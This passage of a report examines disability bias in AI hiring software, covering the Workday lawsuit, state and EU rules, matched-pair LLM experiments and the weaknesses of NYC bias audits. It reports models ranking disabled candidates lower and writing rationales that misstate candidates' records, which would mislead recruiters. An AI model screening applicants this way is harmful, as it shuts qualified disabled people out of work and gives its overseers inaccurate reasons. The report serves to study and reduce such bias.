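Her amended complaint alleges that the software uses information that often goes with illness, such as interruptions in employment, medical leave, and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Software that marks down employment gaps would disadvantage a person who took a year off for chemotherapy, even if it never processed their diagnosis. The EEOC described almost the same problem in 2022, using the example of a chatbot that rejected anyone who reported a significant gap in their work history.

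On 22 June 2026, Lin refused to dismiss the amended claim, in a fairly narrow ruling. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Workday had objected that the allegations about proxies were a new theory Lin had not authorised, but she found that they fell within the permission she had given. HR Dive presents the ruling as slightly more favourable to Hughes, reporting that Lin thought the new complaint had strengthened Hughes's claim by connecting the rejections to medical leave and recovery.

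Neither account suggests that Lin has decided whether Workday's software uses employment gaps. Maatman and colleagues quote a part of the complaint that describes what hiring algorithms "can" do. Hughes will have to find out from Workday what its tools actually did with her applications.

Workday says the claims are false. It told reporters that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes", that its technology "looks only at job qualifications", and that it tests its products rigorously to make sure they don't harm protected groups. If the evidence shows that customers do have full control, that could defeat the argument that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

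The statement about qualifications is a weaker answer to Hughes. She does not need to show that the software had information about her cancer, because the software can treat an unbroken work history as a qualification. An interview scorer that receives no medical information can likewise mark down long silences, short answers or an even tone. The employer would then have to justify using those features to measure ability to do the job.

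Workday also asked to appeal the age ruling immediately to the federal appeals court, and Lin refused in early July 2026, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. There is no public sign of a later ruling on the disability claims as of early December 2026.

### California, Colorado, Illinois and the European Union

Some states have written their own rules for AI in hiring. The table's entries for three of them are based on National Law Review and are current as of March 2026. The last row covers the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems largely as products.

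| Place | When the employer is at fault | Other main rules | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | An automated system discriminates, by intent or by disparate impact | Vendors can be liable as agents. Employers keep records for four years. | 1 October 2025 |
| Illinois | AI "has the effect of" discriminating | Employers must tell applicants that they use AI. Penalties reach $70,000 a violation for repeat offenders. | 1 January 2026 |
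| Colorado | The employer fails to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Employers carry out impact assessments and notify applicants. | Due on 30 June 2026, after one delay |
| European Union | The AI Act sets safety and quality requirements and leaves discrimination claims to other laws | Hiring and exam-marking systems are "high-risk" and need good data, human oversight and accessible design. | High-risk duties do not apply yet |

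California's rules are probably the most useful to a disabled applicant. They cover both disparate impact and vendors, and they make an employer's bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence. They may also help people who live outside California. In the June 2026 ruling, Lin let Mobley and the other plaintiffs sue under California law partly because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from its headquarters in the state.

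In Illinois, the tax preparer could complain to the state about the software's effect without proving that anyone meant to exclude him. Under Colorado's law, an employer would have a defence if it followed the AI risk framework published by NIST, the federal standards agency, and private individuals could not sue. Colorado's rules also cover education. Texas, by contrast, requires proof of intent, and disparate impact alone does not prove it.

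Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that infer people's emotions from their faces or voices at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. American law leaves the use of such systems to be argued case by case. An employer in Paris therefore can't use software to judge whether an applicant sounds enthusiastic. The ban would not help the tax preparer, because his low marks came from a transcript.

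## Experiments that change only the disability label

To win a claim like Hughes's, an applicant has to connect a rejection to a disability, and a single rejection is rarely enough to establish the cause. Researchers can avoid this problem by running the software themselves. They give an LLM two applications that are identical except that one reveals a disability, repeat this many times, and count how often it picks each version.

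These experiments are matched-pair tests, like the one Kharchenko and colleagues ran on hedging, but they change only the disability label. The label may be a ticked box, a sentence on the CV or an award for disabled students. Economists have long tested human employers in the same way, by answering job adverts with invented applications.

If two job applications match in education, work history and wording and differ only in the disability label, a consistent gap between their results has to come from the label. Researchers don't need to know which applicant would do the job better, because the two are otherwise identical on paper. Repeating the comparison matters because an LLM can answer the same request differently each time.

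### GPT-4 and the disability awards

According to the University of Washington (2024), doctoral student Kate Glazko noticed recruiters posting online that they used ChatGPT to summarise and rank CVs. Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues then tested how implying a disability on a CV affected GPT-based screening in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024).

The researchers started with the real CV of one of their team, a disabled graduate student in computer science. To make each enhanced version, they added four items that all named a disability: a finalist's place for a leadership award, a $2,000 scholarship, a seat on a student panel and membership of a national student association. These items made up less than 7% of the CV. GPT-4 compared each enhanced CV with the original ten times, for a student research job at a large software company.

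GPT-4 ranked the enhanced CV first in 15 of 60 trials, although that CV contained everything in the original plus four more achievements and should have ranked first every time.

| Disability named in the added items | Times first out of 10, GPT-4 | Times first out of 10, customised GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Disability in general | 5 | 10 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
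| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |

When the researchers gave GPT-4 two copies of the original CV, it declared a tie in seven of ten trials, but it never did so when one CV mentioned a disability. In separate checks, GPT-4 did not penalise extra awards unrelated to disability.

GPT-4 also had to list the pros and cons of each candidate. In these lists, it often treated the four items as evidence about the rest of the career. It called the research of the candidate with cerebral palsy "narrow", and wrote that the autistic candidate put less emphasis on leadership, although that CV had the extra leadership award. It mentioned diversity, equity and inclusion 290 times when discussing the enhanced CVs and 113 times when discussing the original. It used the word "commendable" 30 times, always about an enhanced CV and usually just before a criticism. The lists may not describe how the model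 reached its ranking, but they would mislead a recruiter who read them about the candidate.

The last column of the table shows results from a customised version of GPT-4, which the researchers told not to be ableist and to apply principles of disability justice. It put the enhanced CV first in 37 of 60 trials. A single paragraph of instructions produced a large improvement overall, but results for depression did not improve and the autism CV still lost seven times in ten. The instructions also told the model to advocate for inclusive hiring. Because the disabled candidate was always the stronger one, the experiment can't show whether the model judged the awards more fairly or favoured disabled candidates. A trial with a weaker disabled candidate would have distinguished these explanations.

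Other evidence on such prompts is mixed. The Institute for Employment Studies' *Supporting employers to recruit disabled people and people with health conditions* (2026), a review for the British government, concludes that inclusive AI prompts can reduce bias among recruiting managers but finds no evidence that employers then hire more disabled people. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites research on race and gender in which simple anti-bias prompts stopped working once the researchers added realistic context.

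Glazko and colleagues tested one CV for one job on GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. Ten runs on the same CV measure how consistently GPT-4 treats that CV, not how it treats ten different applicants. The experiment showed that the problem could occur in a tool recruiters were using, but it can't show how often the problem occurs in hiring generally.

### Answering yes, no or "I do not want to answer"

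Many employers ask applicants about disability on a separate form, to monitor diversity. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, tested what happens if the answer reaches the LLM. They created three profiles with the same name, gender and race. One candidate reported a current or past disability, another reported never having had one, and the third answered "I do not want to answer". The model was told that the candidates had similar qualifications and had to pick one.

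The researchers tested five small or inexpensive LLMs (GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2) on 16 occupations in which disabled and non-disabled people have similar employment rates. An unbiased model would choose each candidate about a third of the time. All five models chose the candidate without a disability most often, and the choices were unbalanced in every occupation.

Candidates who declined to answer also did worse than those who said "no", but how they compared with those who said "yes" depended on the model. Llama 3.2 and Mistral favoured the candidate who declined over the one who said "yes", while GPT-4o mini did the reverse. A disabled applicant who doesn't know which model the employer uses therefore can't tell whether saying "yes" or declining to answer is safer.

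When choosing a designer, Mistral wrote that the man who reported no disability "has built a career without needing accommodations" and might therefore be more adaptable and self-assured. An employer can avoid this particular problem by not giving the software the form on which applicants report disabilities.

### A larger test on newer models

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on CVs for 177 American occupations. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates. A block near the top of each CV stated the candidate's gender and race, and whether they reported a disability. Unlike the earlier experiments, this one paired candidates with different qualifications, and the researchers used a regression to separate the label's effect from those of schooling, grades, skills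 and experience.

Twenty of the models had gone through alignment, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences. Employers use models of this kind. On average, the aligned models' odds of choosing a disabled candidate were about 6% lower than for an equivalent candidate without a disability, which means they would choose the disabled candidate about 48 times in 100. Some of the models favoured disabled candidates.

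Human employers appear to treat disabled applicants much worse than LLMs do. Wang and colleagues compare their result with a meta-analysis of field experiments from 2005 to 2020, in which employers gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses. The comparison is loose, because the field experiments measured real employers' replies to applications, while the LLMs chose between two CVs in a simulation. Still, it is the best evidence that an LLM screener might treat a disclosed disability more fairly than the recruiter it replaces. The researchers worry that LLMs could repeat the same pattern across the whole labour market, whereas discrimination by human employers is concentrated in a minority of firms and could in principle be tackled firm by firm. For disability, their finding that the direction of the effect varies between models weakens that argument somewhat.

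The same models favoured women by about 13% and Black candidates by about 8%. The effects added up, with no significant interaction between disability and either gender or race. On these figures, a disabled woman had slightly better odds than a non-disabled man.

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disability penalty to alignment. In ten comparisons between an aligned model and the untuned version it came from, alignment made the penalty 152% larger. But it also raised the weight on each qualification in the CV by between 235% and 352%. The disability penalty was therefore equivalent to losing about 1.6 years of education in the untuned models and about 0.9 years in the aligned ones. After alignment, the label changed more decisions but mattered less relative to qualifications.

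One plausible cause is the training data, though the evidence comes from a single family of models. The researchers examined the safety examples used to align Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish their data, and found that 34% fewer examples argued for the equal standing of disabled people than for the equal standing of gender groups.

When a CV listed no work experience, the odds were about 11% lower for disabled candidates, compared with 7% when it listed some. The larger penalty would hurt people whose disability has kept them out of work, who may already lose points for the gap.

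### The language models use about disabled candidates

A model can recommend someone and still describe them in demeaning terms. *ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) studied these descriptions by asking six LLMs, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5, to write a conversation between two hiring managers about a candidate for a job as a teacher or software engineer. The candidate could be blind or autistic or have cerebral palsy, and some profiles added a gender, a nationality or a caste, the inherited rank that still affects hiring in India. The researchers checked the resulting 2,820 conversations for eight kinds of harm.

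| Harm | What counts |
|---|---|
| One-size-fits-all ableism | Assuming that everyone with a disability has the same traits or needs |
| Infantilisation | Doubting the candidate's competence or independence |
| Technoableism | Treating technology as a way to fix the person |
| Anticipated ableism | Worrying about how clients, parents or colleagues will react |
| Ability saviourism | Offering help that nobody has asked for |
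| Inspiration porn | Admiring the candidate for being disabled |
| Superhumanisation | Crediting the candidate with extraordinary gifts because of the disability |
| Tokenism | Valuing the candidate mainly as a gain for diversity |

At least one of these appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates. The models most often presented technology as a fix for blind candidates and described autistic candidates as having exceptional concentration. One Gemini conversation included the suggestion that an autistic developer might write "bug-free code", which sounds like praise but sets a standard no programmer meets.

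The last three harms in the table can apply to any marginalised group. They rose by 10% to 51% when a disabled candidate was also a woman, transgender or Dalit (from the lowest castes), but by only 6% when the candidate was a man or a Brahmin, the highest caste. The conversations often presented disabled Dalit candidates as symbols of resilience or as a way to meet a quota.

OpenAI's moderation tool, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, Perspective API and Detoxify caught none of this, and all gave scores near zero. These safety tools look mainly for insults, threats and hate, and a manager who says a blind teacher would inspire the pupils uses none of these. An employer who relied on such a tool to check an LLM's notes on candidates would get no warning.

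The 99.7% figure needs careful interpretation. The same method found a harm in 43.3% of the 60 conversations about a candidate with no stated identity, so it probably flags some ordinary talk. Five of the eight harms can hardly occur unless someone mentions a disability, which makes a large gap almost certain. GPT-5 did most of the labelling and agreed fairly well with the human experts. The prompt also told the two managers the candidate's identity and gave them little else to discuss. Most importantly, Phutane and colleagues measured what was said about candidates, not who was selected, so the result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' small penalty.

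### Why the results differ

The difference in task probably explains much of the difference in the size of the effect. Suppose a model scores every CV out of 100 and takes off half a point for a disability. If two candidates are otherwise equal, the disabled one always loses. If most candidates differ by several points, the half point changes very few results. Kamruzzaman and Kim's candidates were otherwise identical, and those of Wang and colleagues were not, so a similar bias could have a very large effect in the first experiment and a slight one in the second. An employer with hundreds of similar applicants near a cut-off may be closer to the first experiment.

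Letting the model declare a tie would help only partly. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, gave nine models equally qualified candidates of different races and genders. The models often picked one even when they were allowed to choose neither.

The form of the label matters too. An award from a disability organisation suggests activism as well as disability, and GPT-4's written reasons were at least as critical of the activism as of the disability. The line "reports a disability" suggests only a disability, without identifying which one, so the average in Wang and colleagues' experiment could hide differences between disabilities as large as the one Glazko and colleagues found between blindness and autism.

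*Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) reports that six LLMs gave more cautious advice about everyday social situations when the user disclosed autism. Autistic adults found this helpful in some situations and patronising in others. In hiring, the same caution could count against an applicant who disclosed autism.

Results also go out of date. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on CVs with typically Black and typically White names. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points. Every later model either favoured Black names or showed no significant gap, and GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender. They did not test disability, but the racial gap reversed within about a year, so GPT-4's rankings may not describe current software. There appears to be no published test of a disability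 label on models released in 2026.

### What a label can't reveal

In all of these experiments, the quality of the writing doesn't differ between disabled and non-disabled candidates. Glazko and colleagues used the same CV throughout, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write the job descriptions in a neutral style, and Kamruzzaman and Kim's profiles contained no prose by the candidate. If the writing differed, researchers couldn't attribute the gap to the label. Keeping the writing the same also means that the experiments can't detect a penalty for how someone speaks or writes.

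The tax preparer lost points because of how he spoke. A scorer could give a fluent answer the same score with and without the statement "I have a stutter", and so pass the researchers' test, but still give him 9 out of 20. He might never have disclosed his stutter, in which case there was no label. Detecting his problem would take a test that varies the delivery itself.

Research on gender suggests that experiments that change only the label could miss a large part of an evaluator's bias. Keita and colleagues gave five models versions of the same CVs with different names, pronouns and descriptive phrases, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The male versions got higher salary estimates. The researchers then tested the two kinds of cue separately in four of the models. The male name and pronouns raised the estimate in four of eight tests, and the male-coded wording raised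 it in all eight. Where the name and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. The researchers deliberately chose stereotyped wording, so the proportions would differ for real CVs, but changing only the names would have missed much of the effect.

Data from real applicants can capture differences that changing a label does not. Glazko and colleagues cite a 2023 study of an interactive hiring assessment, covering 400,000 people, that compared candidates who used accommodations for colour blindness, dyslexia or ADHD with those who did not. It found that the developers' methods for preventing unequal results worked. This is a better result than in most of the label experiments, but it applies only to people who used an accommodation and does not show how software would score a spoken answer.

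## Why selection-rate audits miss disability

The bias audits that employers and vendors commission mostly use records of real applicants, so they could in principle catch the penalty for delivery that label experiments miss. An auditor compares the share of each group that the software passed. But most audits leave disability out, and an audit that included it could still clear software that rejects nearly everyone with a speech disability.

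### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the number of its members the software passes, divided by the number it assesses. The impact ratio compares that rate with the highest one:

Impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the most-selected group's selection rate

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how to calculate an impact ratio. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8.

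Under the four-fifths rule, American enforcement agencies generally treat a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The EEOC has called it "merely a rule of thumb", so the ratio alone can't prove or rule out discrimination. The rule covers "any race, sex, or ethnic group", but not disability. Under the ADA, a criterion can be unlawful because it screens out a single disabled person, whatever the group's selection rate.

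The rule comes from federal guidelines on hiring tests that the EEOC now plans to withdraw. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. According to National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, but the EEOC had not issued one when the article appeared. Withdrawal would not stop New York City's audits, because the city has written the formula into its own rules.

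### New York City's audits

New York's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" must have it audited every year, publish a summary of the results online and tell applicants that they use the tool.

The Rules of the City of New York, under *Bias Audit*, set out two calculations. If the software selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If it scores them, the auditor uses the "scoring rate" instead, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants.

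The median is a poor cutoff for auditing a firm that interviews only the top fifth. Suppose half of a group scored above the median but nobody reached the top fifth. The group's impact ratio would be about 1.0, yet none of its members would get an interview. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, used theoretical examples to show that the measures the city proposed for scoring tools underestimate bias.

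The law requires the audits to cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not disability or age. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) that the required categories match those in a report that employers file with the EEOC. Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every published audit covered only the required groups.

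The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit shows 0.3 can publish the result and keep using the software.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the audits and notices required by New York City's Local Law 144. Of 391 employers, only 18 had published audits and 13 had published notices. The rest may not have broken the law, because it covers only software that carries more weight than any other factor or overrules human judgement, and each employer decides whether its software does. Two firms could use the same product and only one would need an audit. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

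Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime, partly because auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors.

Gerchick and colleagues analysed 116 published audits and found that 83% lacked race or sex information for some applicants. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants, and in some cases auditors had generated the scores at random, which gives an applicant no information about the software. Still, 53% of the audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8, so they do find gaps in the categories they cover.

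Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by mid-2025. Employers may now face more pressure, since the law firm WilmerHale's client note *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement by the department in general.

The notice is probably the most useful part of the law for disabled applicants, because it may prompt them to ask for an accommodation. The city doesn't require employers to offer a human alternative, but disability law sometimes does.

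### Disabilities differ

Suppose an employer adds disability to its audit. Of 2,000 applicants, 100 disclose a disability, and ten of those have a speech disability.

| Group | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosed disability | 1,900 | 950 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Any disclosed disability | 100 | 46 | 46% | 0.92 |
| Speech disability | 10 | 1 | 10% | 0.20 |
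| Other disabilities | 90 | 45 | 50% | 1.00 |

An auditor who compares the selection rate of all disabled applicants with that of everyone else gets a ratio of 0.92 and clears the software, even though applicants with speech disabilities passed at one fifth of the rate of other applicants.

The ten are too small a part of the disabled group to pull its average down much. If all other applicants pass at the same rate, the disabled group's impact ratio is:

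1 − s × (1 − r)

Here s is the subgroup's share of disabled applicants and r is its own impact ratio. In the example, s is 0.1 and r is 0.2, which gives an overall ratio of 0.92. If the software had rejected all ten members of the subgroup, the overall ratio would still have been 0.90. If the subgroup made up a fifth of disabled applicants and the software rejected every member, the ratio would be 0.8, which is still not below the 0.8 threshold.

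A wheelchair user, someone with diabetes and someone who stutters share a legal category, but software assessing a recorded interview is likely to misinterpret the speech of only the person who stutters. *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, 2018) gives a similar example, in which 50 of 1,000 applicants are disabled and the employer wants to interview 20. Equal selection rates would put one disabled person on the shortlist. But if five of the 50 use a screen reader or magnifier, and the online test penalises slow responses, the software could exclude all five and still meet the target by choosing one of the other 45.

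### The numbers are small

Reporting speech disabilities separately would reveal the 10% selection rate, but ten people are too few to estimate it precisely. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true selection rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For one pass in ten, the exact interval runs from 0.3% to 44.5%. Dividing by the 50% rate for other applicants gives an impact ratio between almost zero and 0.89. The auditor has good evidence that applicants with speech disabilities do worse, but can't be confident that their impact ratio is below 0.8.

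Smaller gaps are harder to detect. If three of the ten had passed, the interval would run from about 7% to 65%, which includes 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 30%, the auditor would need nearly 50 applicants with speech disabilities. At ten in every 2,000, that means nearly 10,000 applicants in total.

Checking many small groups also produces false alarms. In a group of ten people with a true pass rate of 50%, there is about a 1% chance that no more than one will pass. An auditor who checked 20 such groups would have about a 19% chance of seeing at least one result that bad by luck.

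New York lets auditors leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The ten applicants make up 0.5%, so an auditor could leave out their ratio even if the city added disability to the law. The auditor would still have to publish how many there were and their selection rate, so a careful reader could spot the problem.

The city's own example of an audit shows how unstable impact ratios are for small groups. Software scores applicants for "culture fit", and two of four Pacific Islander women score above the median, giving an impact ratio of 0.67. If a third had scored above the median, the ratio would have been 1.00.

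### Many people do not disclose

Applicants have good reason not to answer a diversity form's question about disability. Trewin cites a field experiment in which cover letters that mentioned a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome got 26% fewer positive responses, even though neither condition was likely to affect productivity in those jobs.

Anyone who says nothing about a disability, or ticks "no", is counted in the comparison group. Suppose the 1,900 applicants in the example include 30 who have speech disabilities but didn't disclose them, and the software passed three of those. They hardly affect the group's selection rate, which would be 50.6% without them. But if all 30 had disclosed, the auditor would have seen four passes among 40 people with speech disabilities, with a confidence interval of about 3% to 24%. That would have been clear evidence that the ratio of selection rates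 was well below 0.8.

Overall, the disabled group would have had 49 passes among 130 applicants, or 38%, and its ratio would have been 0.74 instead of 0.92. But people with other disabilities also don't always disclose them, and if they had, the average would have risen again.

Some applicants who disclose a disability will have received extra time or captions, so their results could make the software look fairer than it is for disabled applicants who took the standard interview.

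Gerchick and colleagues test how much missing answers could matter by assuming that everyone whose group is unknown belongs to one group. They then calculate that group's selection rate as if all of these people had failed and as if all had passed. If 200 applicants in the example had left the disability question blank, the rate for speech disabilities could be anywhere from 0.5% to 96%. These extremes are unlikely, as the researchers say of their own figures, but they show how little an auditor can conclude about a group of ten. The method can't account for disabled people who ticked "no", because nobody knows how many there are.

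### Some applicants leave before they get a score

New York's audits cover only people whom the software assessed. Suppose ten Deaf applicants start a video interview that has no captions, and eight give up. The other two lipread, and one passes. The audit records a selection rate of 50% and an impact ratio of 1.0, although only one of the ten who started passed.

An auditor could count everyone the employer invited, including those who dropped out. But plenty of people abandon applications for reasons unrelated to disability, so the auditor would need to compare the dropout rates of disabled and non-disabled people, which again requires knowing who is disabled. Some people will also decide not to apply when they read that the first stage is a timed video interview, and auditors will have no record of them.

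### Deleting the field leaves its traces

Employers can withhold answers about disability from the software, which Trewin calls "fairness through unawareness". Trewin warns that this approach fails when a disability affects other information the software uses, such as response times. Gaps in employment, the issue in Hughes's claim against Workday, are another example.

The 2025 paper *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* argues that a thorough evaluation has to look for such proxies, because equal impact ratios don't confirm that a model judges qualifications accurately.

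Deleting the field would also prevent an auditor from comparing groups. An employer could instead store the answers separately, keep them out of the software, and let an independent auditor match them to the scores afterwards.

### Whether group figures are worth having

Several scholars think that these problems go deeper than missing data. In *Tackling Algorithmic Disability Discrimination in the Hiring Process* (2022), Buyl, Cociancig and colleagues argue that disability requires a "fundamentally different" approach from other protected characteristics. In *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (2021), Binns and Kirkham make the related point that fairness methods usually assume people fall into neat categories, which is wrong for race and gender too, but especially for disability.

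*What is the Point of Fairness?* (2019) raises the more political objection that fairness tests mostly compare similar cases that differ only in disability and do not address the structures that disadvantage disabled people. For instance, an employer could equalise selection rates by adding points to disabled applicants' scores but keep the two-minute timer that caused the gap.

Trewin suggests looking at individuals instead of groups. If two applicants are equally good at the job, they should get similar results, and an auditor can check this without knowing whether either is disabled. By this standard, the tax preparer's 9 out of 20 is wrong, because a fluent applicant who knew less about tax scored 16. The difficulty is deciding what counts as equally good, because a measure that includes speaking time or marks for clarity brings the bias back.

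One reply to these objections is that some measurement is better than none. Binns and Kirkham accept the objections but still think algorithmic fairness methods could help reduce harm to disabled people. The evidence that human employers discriminate against disabled applicants also comes largely from comparing groups, as in the cover letter experiment. Researchers could not have shown this discrimination without averaging across different people. An audit that ignores disability would miss even software that rejected every disabled applicant.

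This reply is strongest when an audit finds a problem. A low ratio for disabled applicants is a good reason to investigate, even though the group is crude. A ratio of 0.92 is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, but employers may present it as proof. Gerchick and colleagues found vendors doing this with race and sex. One wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't appear to give the number of applicants in each group. Group figures for disability are therefore worth collecting if employers treat a low ratio as a warning and don't take a high one as proof of fairness.

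### Collecting the data without harming applicants

Sharing disability data can harm the people it describes. Trewin recalls that ACT, an American testing organisation, passed college applicants' disability information to colleges and sold it to third parties, and that students sued. Even totals can identify someone. If a small firm publishes that its one Deaf applicant failed, her friends and colleagues may recognise her.

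Software could guess from people's voice or typing whether they are disabled, but this would be a bad way to fill the gaps. Binns and Kirkham cite a warning that tuning speech recognition to people based on AI-inferred disability would be an "ethical minefield". Such guesses could also count as a medical examination, which the ADA forbids before a job offer.

Pooling data from several employers would give a larger sample. Five employers like the one in the example would together have 50 applicants with speech disabilities. If five of them passed, the confidence interval for the pass rate would run from about 3% to 22%, which is low enough to show a serious problem. An independent body could hold the records and release only totals.

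But pooling can hide differences between employers, who may set different time limits or switch captions off. New York already allows pooled audits, and Gerchick and colleagues point out that an employer can rely on one that contains little or none of its own data. They found that different companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer, had posted audits of HireVue tools with identical results, which probably came from the same analysis.

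A voluntary panel avoids some of these problems. A vendor could pay 50 people who stutter to take the interview outside any real application, so nobody's job would depend on what they disclosed. That is as many people who stutter as it could expect among about 10,000 real applicants. The vendor would need to interpret the results carefully, because volunteers may be more comfortable speaking than people who don't volunteer, and an interview with nothing at stake is less stressful. It would also need human experts to mark the same answers, since a selection rate for volunteers has no natural comparison group.

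External testers could do some of the work without applicant data. Trewin proposes sets of test cases that represent a wide range of disabled people. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses invented profiles with different names. Its developers recommend that a complete audit include both matched-pair tests, which show whether the name alone changed a decision, and impact ratios, which describe how groups fared overall. For atypical communication, testers would need recordings and written answers that differ in delivery.

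Nugent and Scott-Parker (2022) want employers, disability rights campaigners and academics to work together to develop ways to validate hiring systems. Outsiders would need access to the software to do this. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that future laws could require companies to let auditors run any test they like through a secure connection, without revealing the model's inner workings. Without that access, a tester might have to apply for real jobs under invented names.

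## What a fairness evaluation of an agentic assessor should include

An agentic assessor chooses the questions and scores the answers, so testers need to check the whole interview, not just the final score.

### What AI interviewers do

*Evaluating Speech-to-Text × LLM × Text-to-Speech Combinations for AI Interview Systems* (Allbert, Yazdani and colleagues, 2025) describes Zara, an AI interviewer developed by the recruitment platform micro1. Zara conducts about 1,500 interviews a day in more than 15 languages. Speech recognition software transcribes each answer as the candidate speaks. An LLM then uses the answer, the earlier conversation, the skills the job requires and any questions the employer has added to write the next question, and a synthetic voice reads it out.

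*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports that, after the interview, micro1's AI Recruiter uses an LLM to rate the candidate on each skill as "Not Familiar", "Junior", "Mid-level" or "Senior", based on the transcript and any coding task. The recruiter receives a report with these ratings, an overall score out of 100, a proctoring score, and a link to the video and transcript. Most recruiters don't use the link.

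*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes a voice agent called Anna that interviews applicants by phone for PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. Anna asks the questions and follows up, but a human recruiter scores the interview and makes the decision.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) classifies recruitment software by whether it may observe, recommend, prepare an action or carry it out. None of the 40 works reviewed shows that software can safely make the final hiring decision.

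### How one misreading spreads

If an agentic assessor had interviewed the tax preparer, it might have rated him "Junior" on property sales because of his garbled answer, repeated that in its notes, ranked him accordingly and sent a rejection. A recruiter who read only the report would have seen a rating and a plausible reason for it.

Suppose an interview has eight answers, and the software garbles the main point of 2% of a fluent speaker's answers and 10% of a stammering speaker's. The chance of at least one garbled answer is about 15% for the fluent speaker and 57% for the stammering speaker.

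People carry early impressions forward too. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, found that recruiters tended to mark later answers much like the first, while a commercial AI tool marked each answer more independently. But that tool scored recorded interviews, and an AI interviewer that adapts its questions could lose this independence.

Zhao and Wei warn that a score for the final output can hide failures earlier in the process. The evaluation set out here therefore has seven parts, some of which researchers have tried much more than others.

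| Part | What it measures | What researchers have tried |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Same content, different delivery | Whether the score depends on how a person speaks | Tests of human raters, and of AI with different accents |
| 2. Splitting the penalty | Whether points are lost in recognition or in scoring | A proposal |
| 3. Results by condition and severity | Who loses points, and how often the decision changes | Common for speech recognition, but not for interview scores |
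| 4. The conversation | Interruptions, time-outs and repeated requests | Tests of separate components |
| 5. Accommodation, privacy and handover | Whether requests work and stay private | Mostly a proposal |
| 6. Relevance to the job | Whether each scored feature predicts good work | Tests of overall scores only |
| 7. Monitoring and appeal | Whether the system stays fair after launch | Mostly a proposal |

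### Same content, different delivery

The basic test is a matched pair of responses with the same words but different delivery. This is harder for speech than for writing. A tester can add a spelling mistake to an essay without changing anything else, but Lin and colleagues point out that a voice carries the words, accent, emotion and speaker's identity together.

A practical test would use real speakers. Someone who stutters answers ten interview questions in his own words. A transcriber writes down what he meant to say, and the speaker checks the transcript. A fluent speaker of the same sex and of similar age and accent then records the checked transcript, and the assessor scores both recordings. The two voices will also differ in ways unrelated to the stutter, so the tester needs many pairs and several fluent speakers to average those differences out.

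No published test of this kind appears to cover disabled people's interview answers. The closest test of AI covers accents. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) cloned 12 voices, one male and one female for each of six English accents. They had each voice ask the same 40 questions, with and without hesitations, and gave the recordings to three models that respond to speech.

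The models were polite to everyone, but their advice to some speakers was sometimes vaguer and shorter. Women with an Eastern European accent got the least helpful answers, averaging 3.15 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for women with a southern British accent. Each combination of accent and sex had only one voice, so the effect of the accent can't be fully separated from that of the individual voice.

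#### Real or synthetic voices

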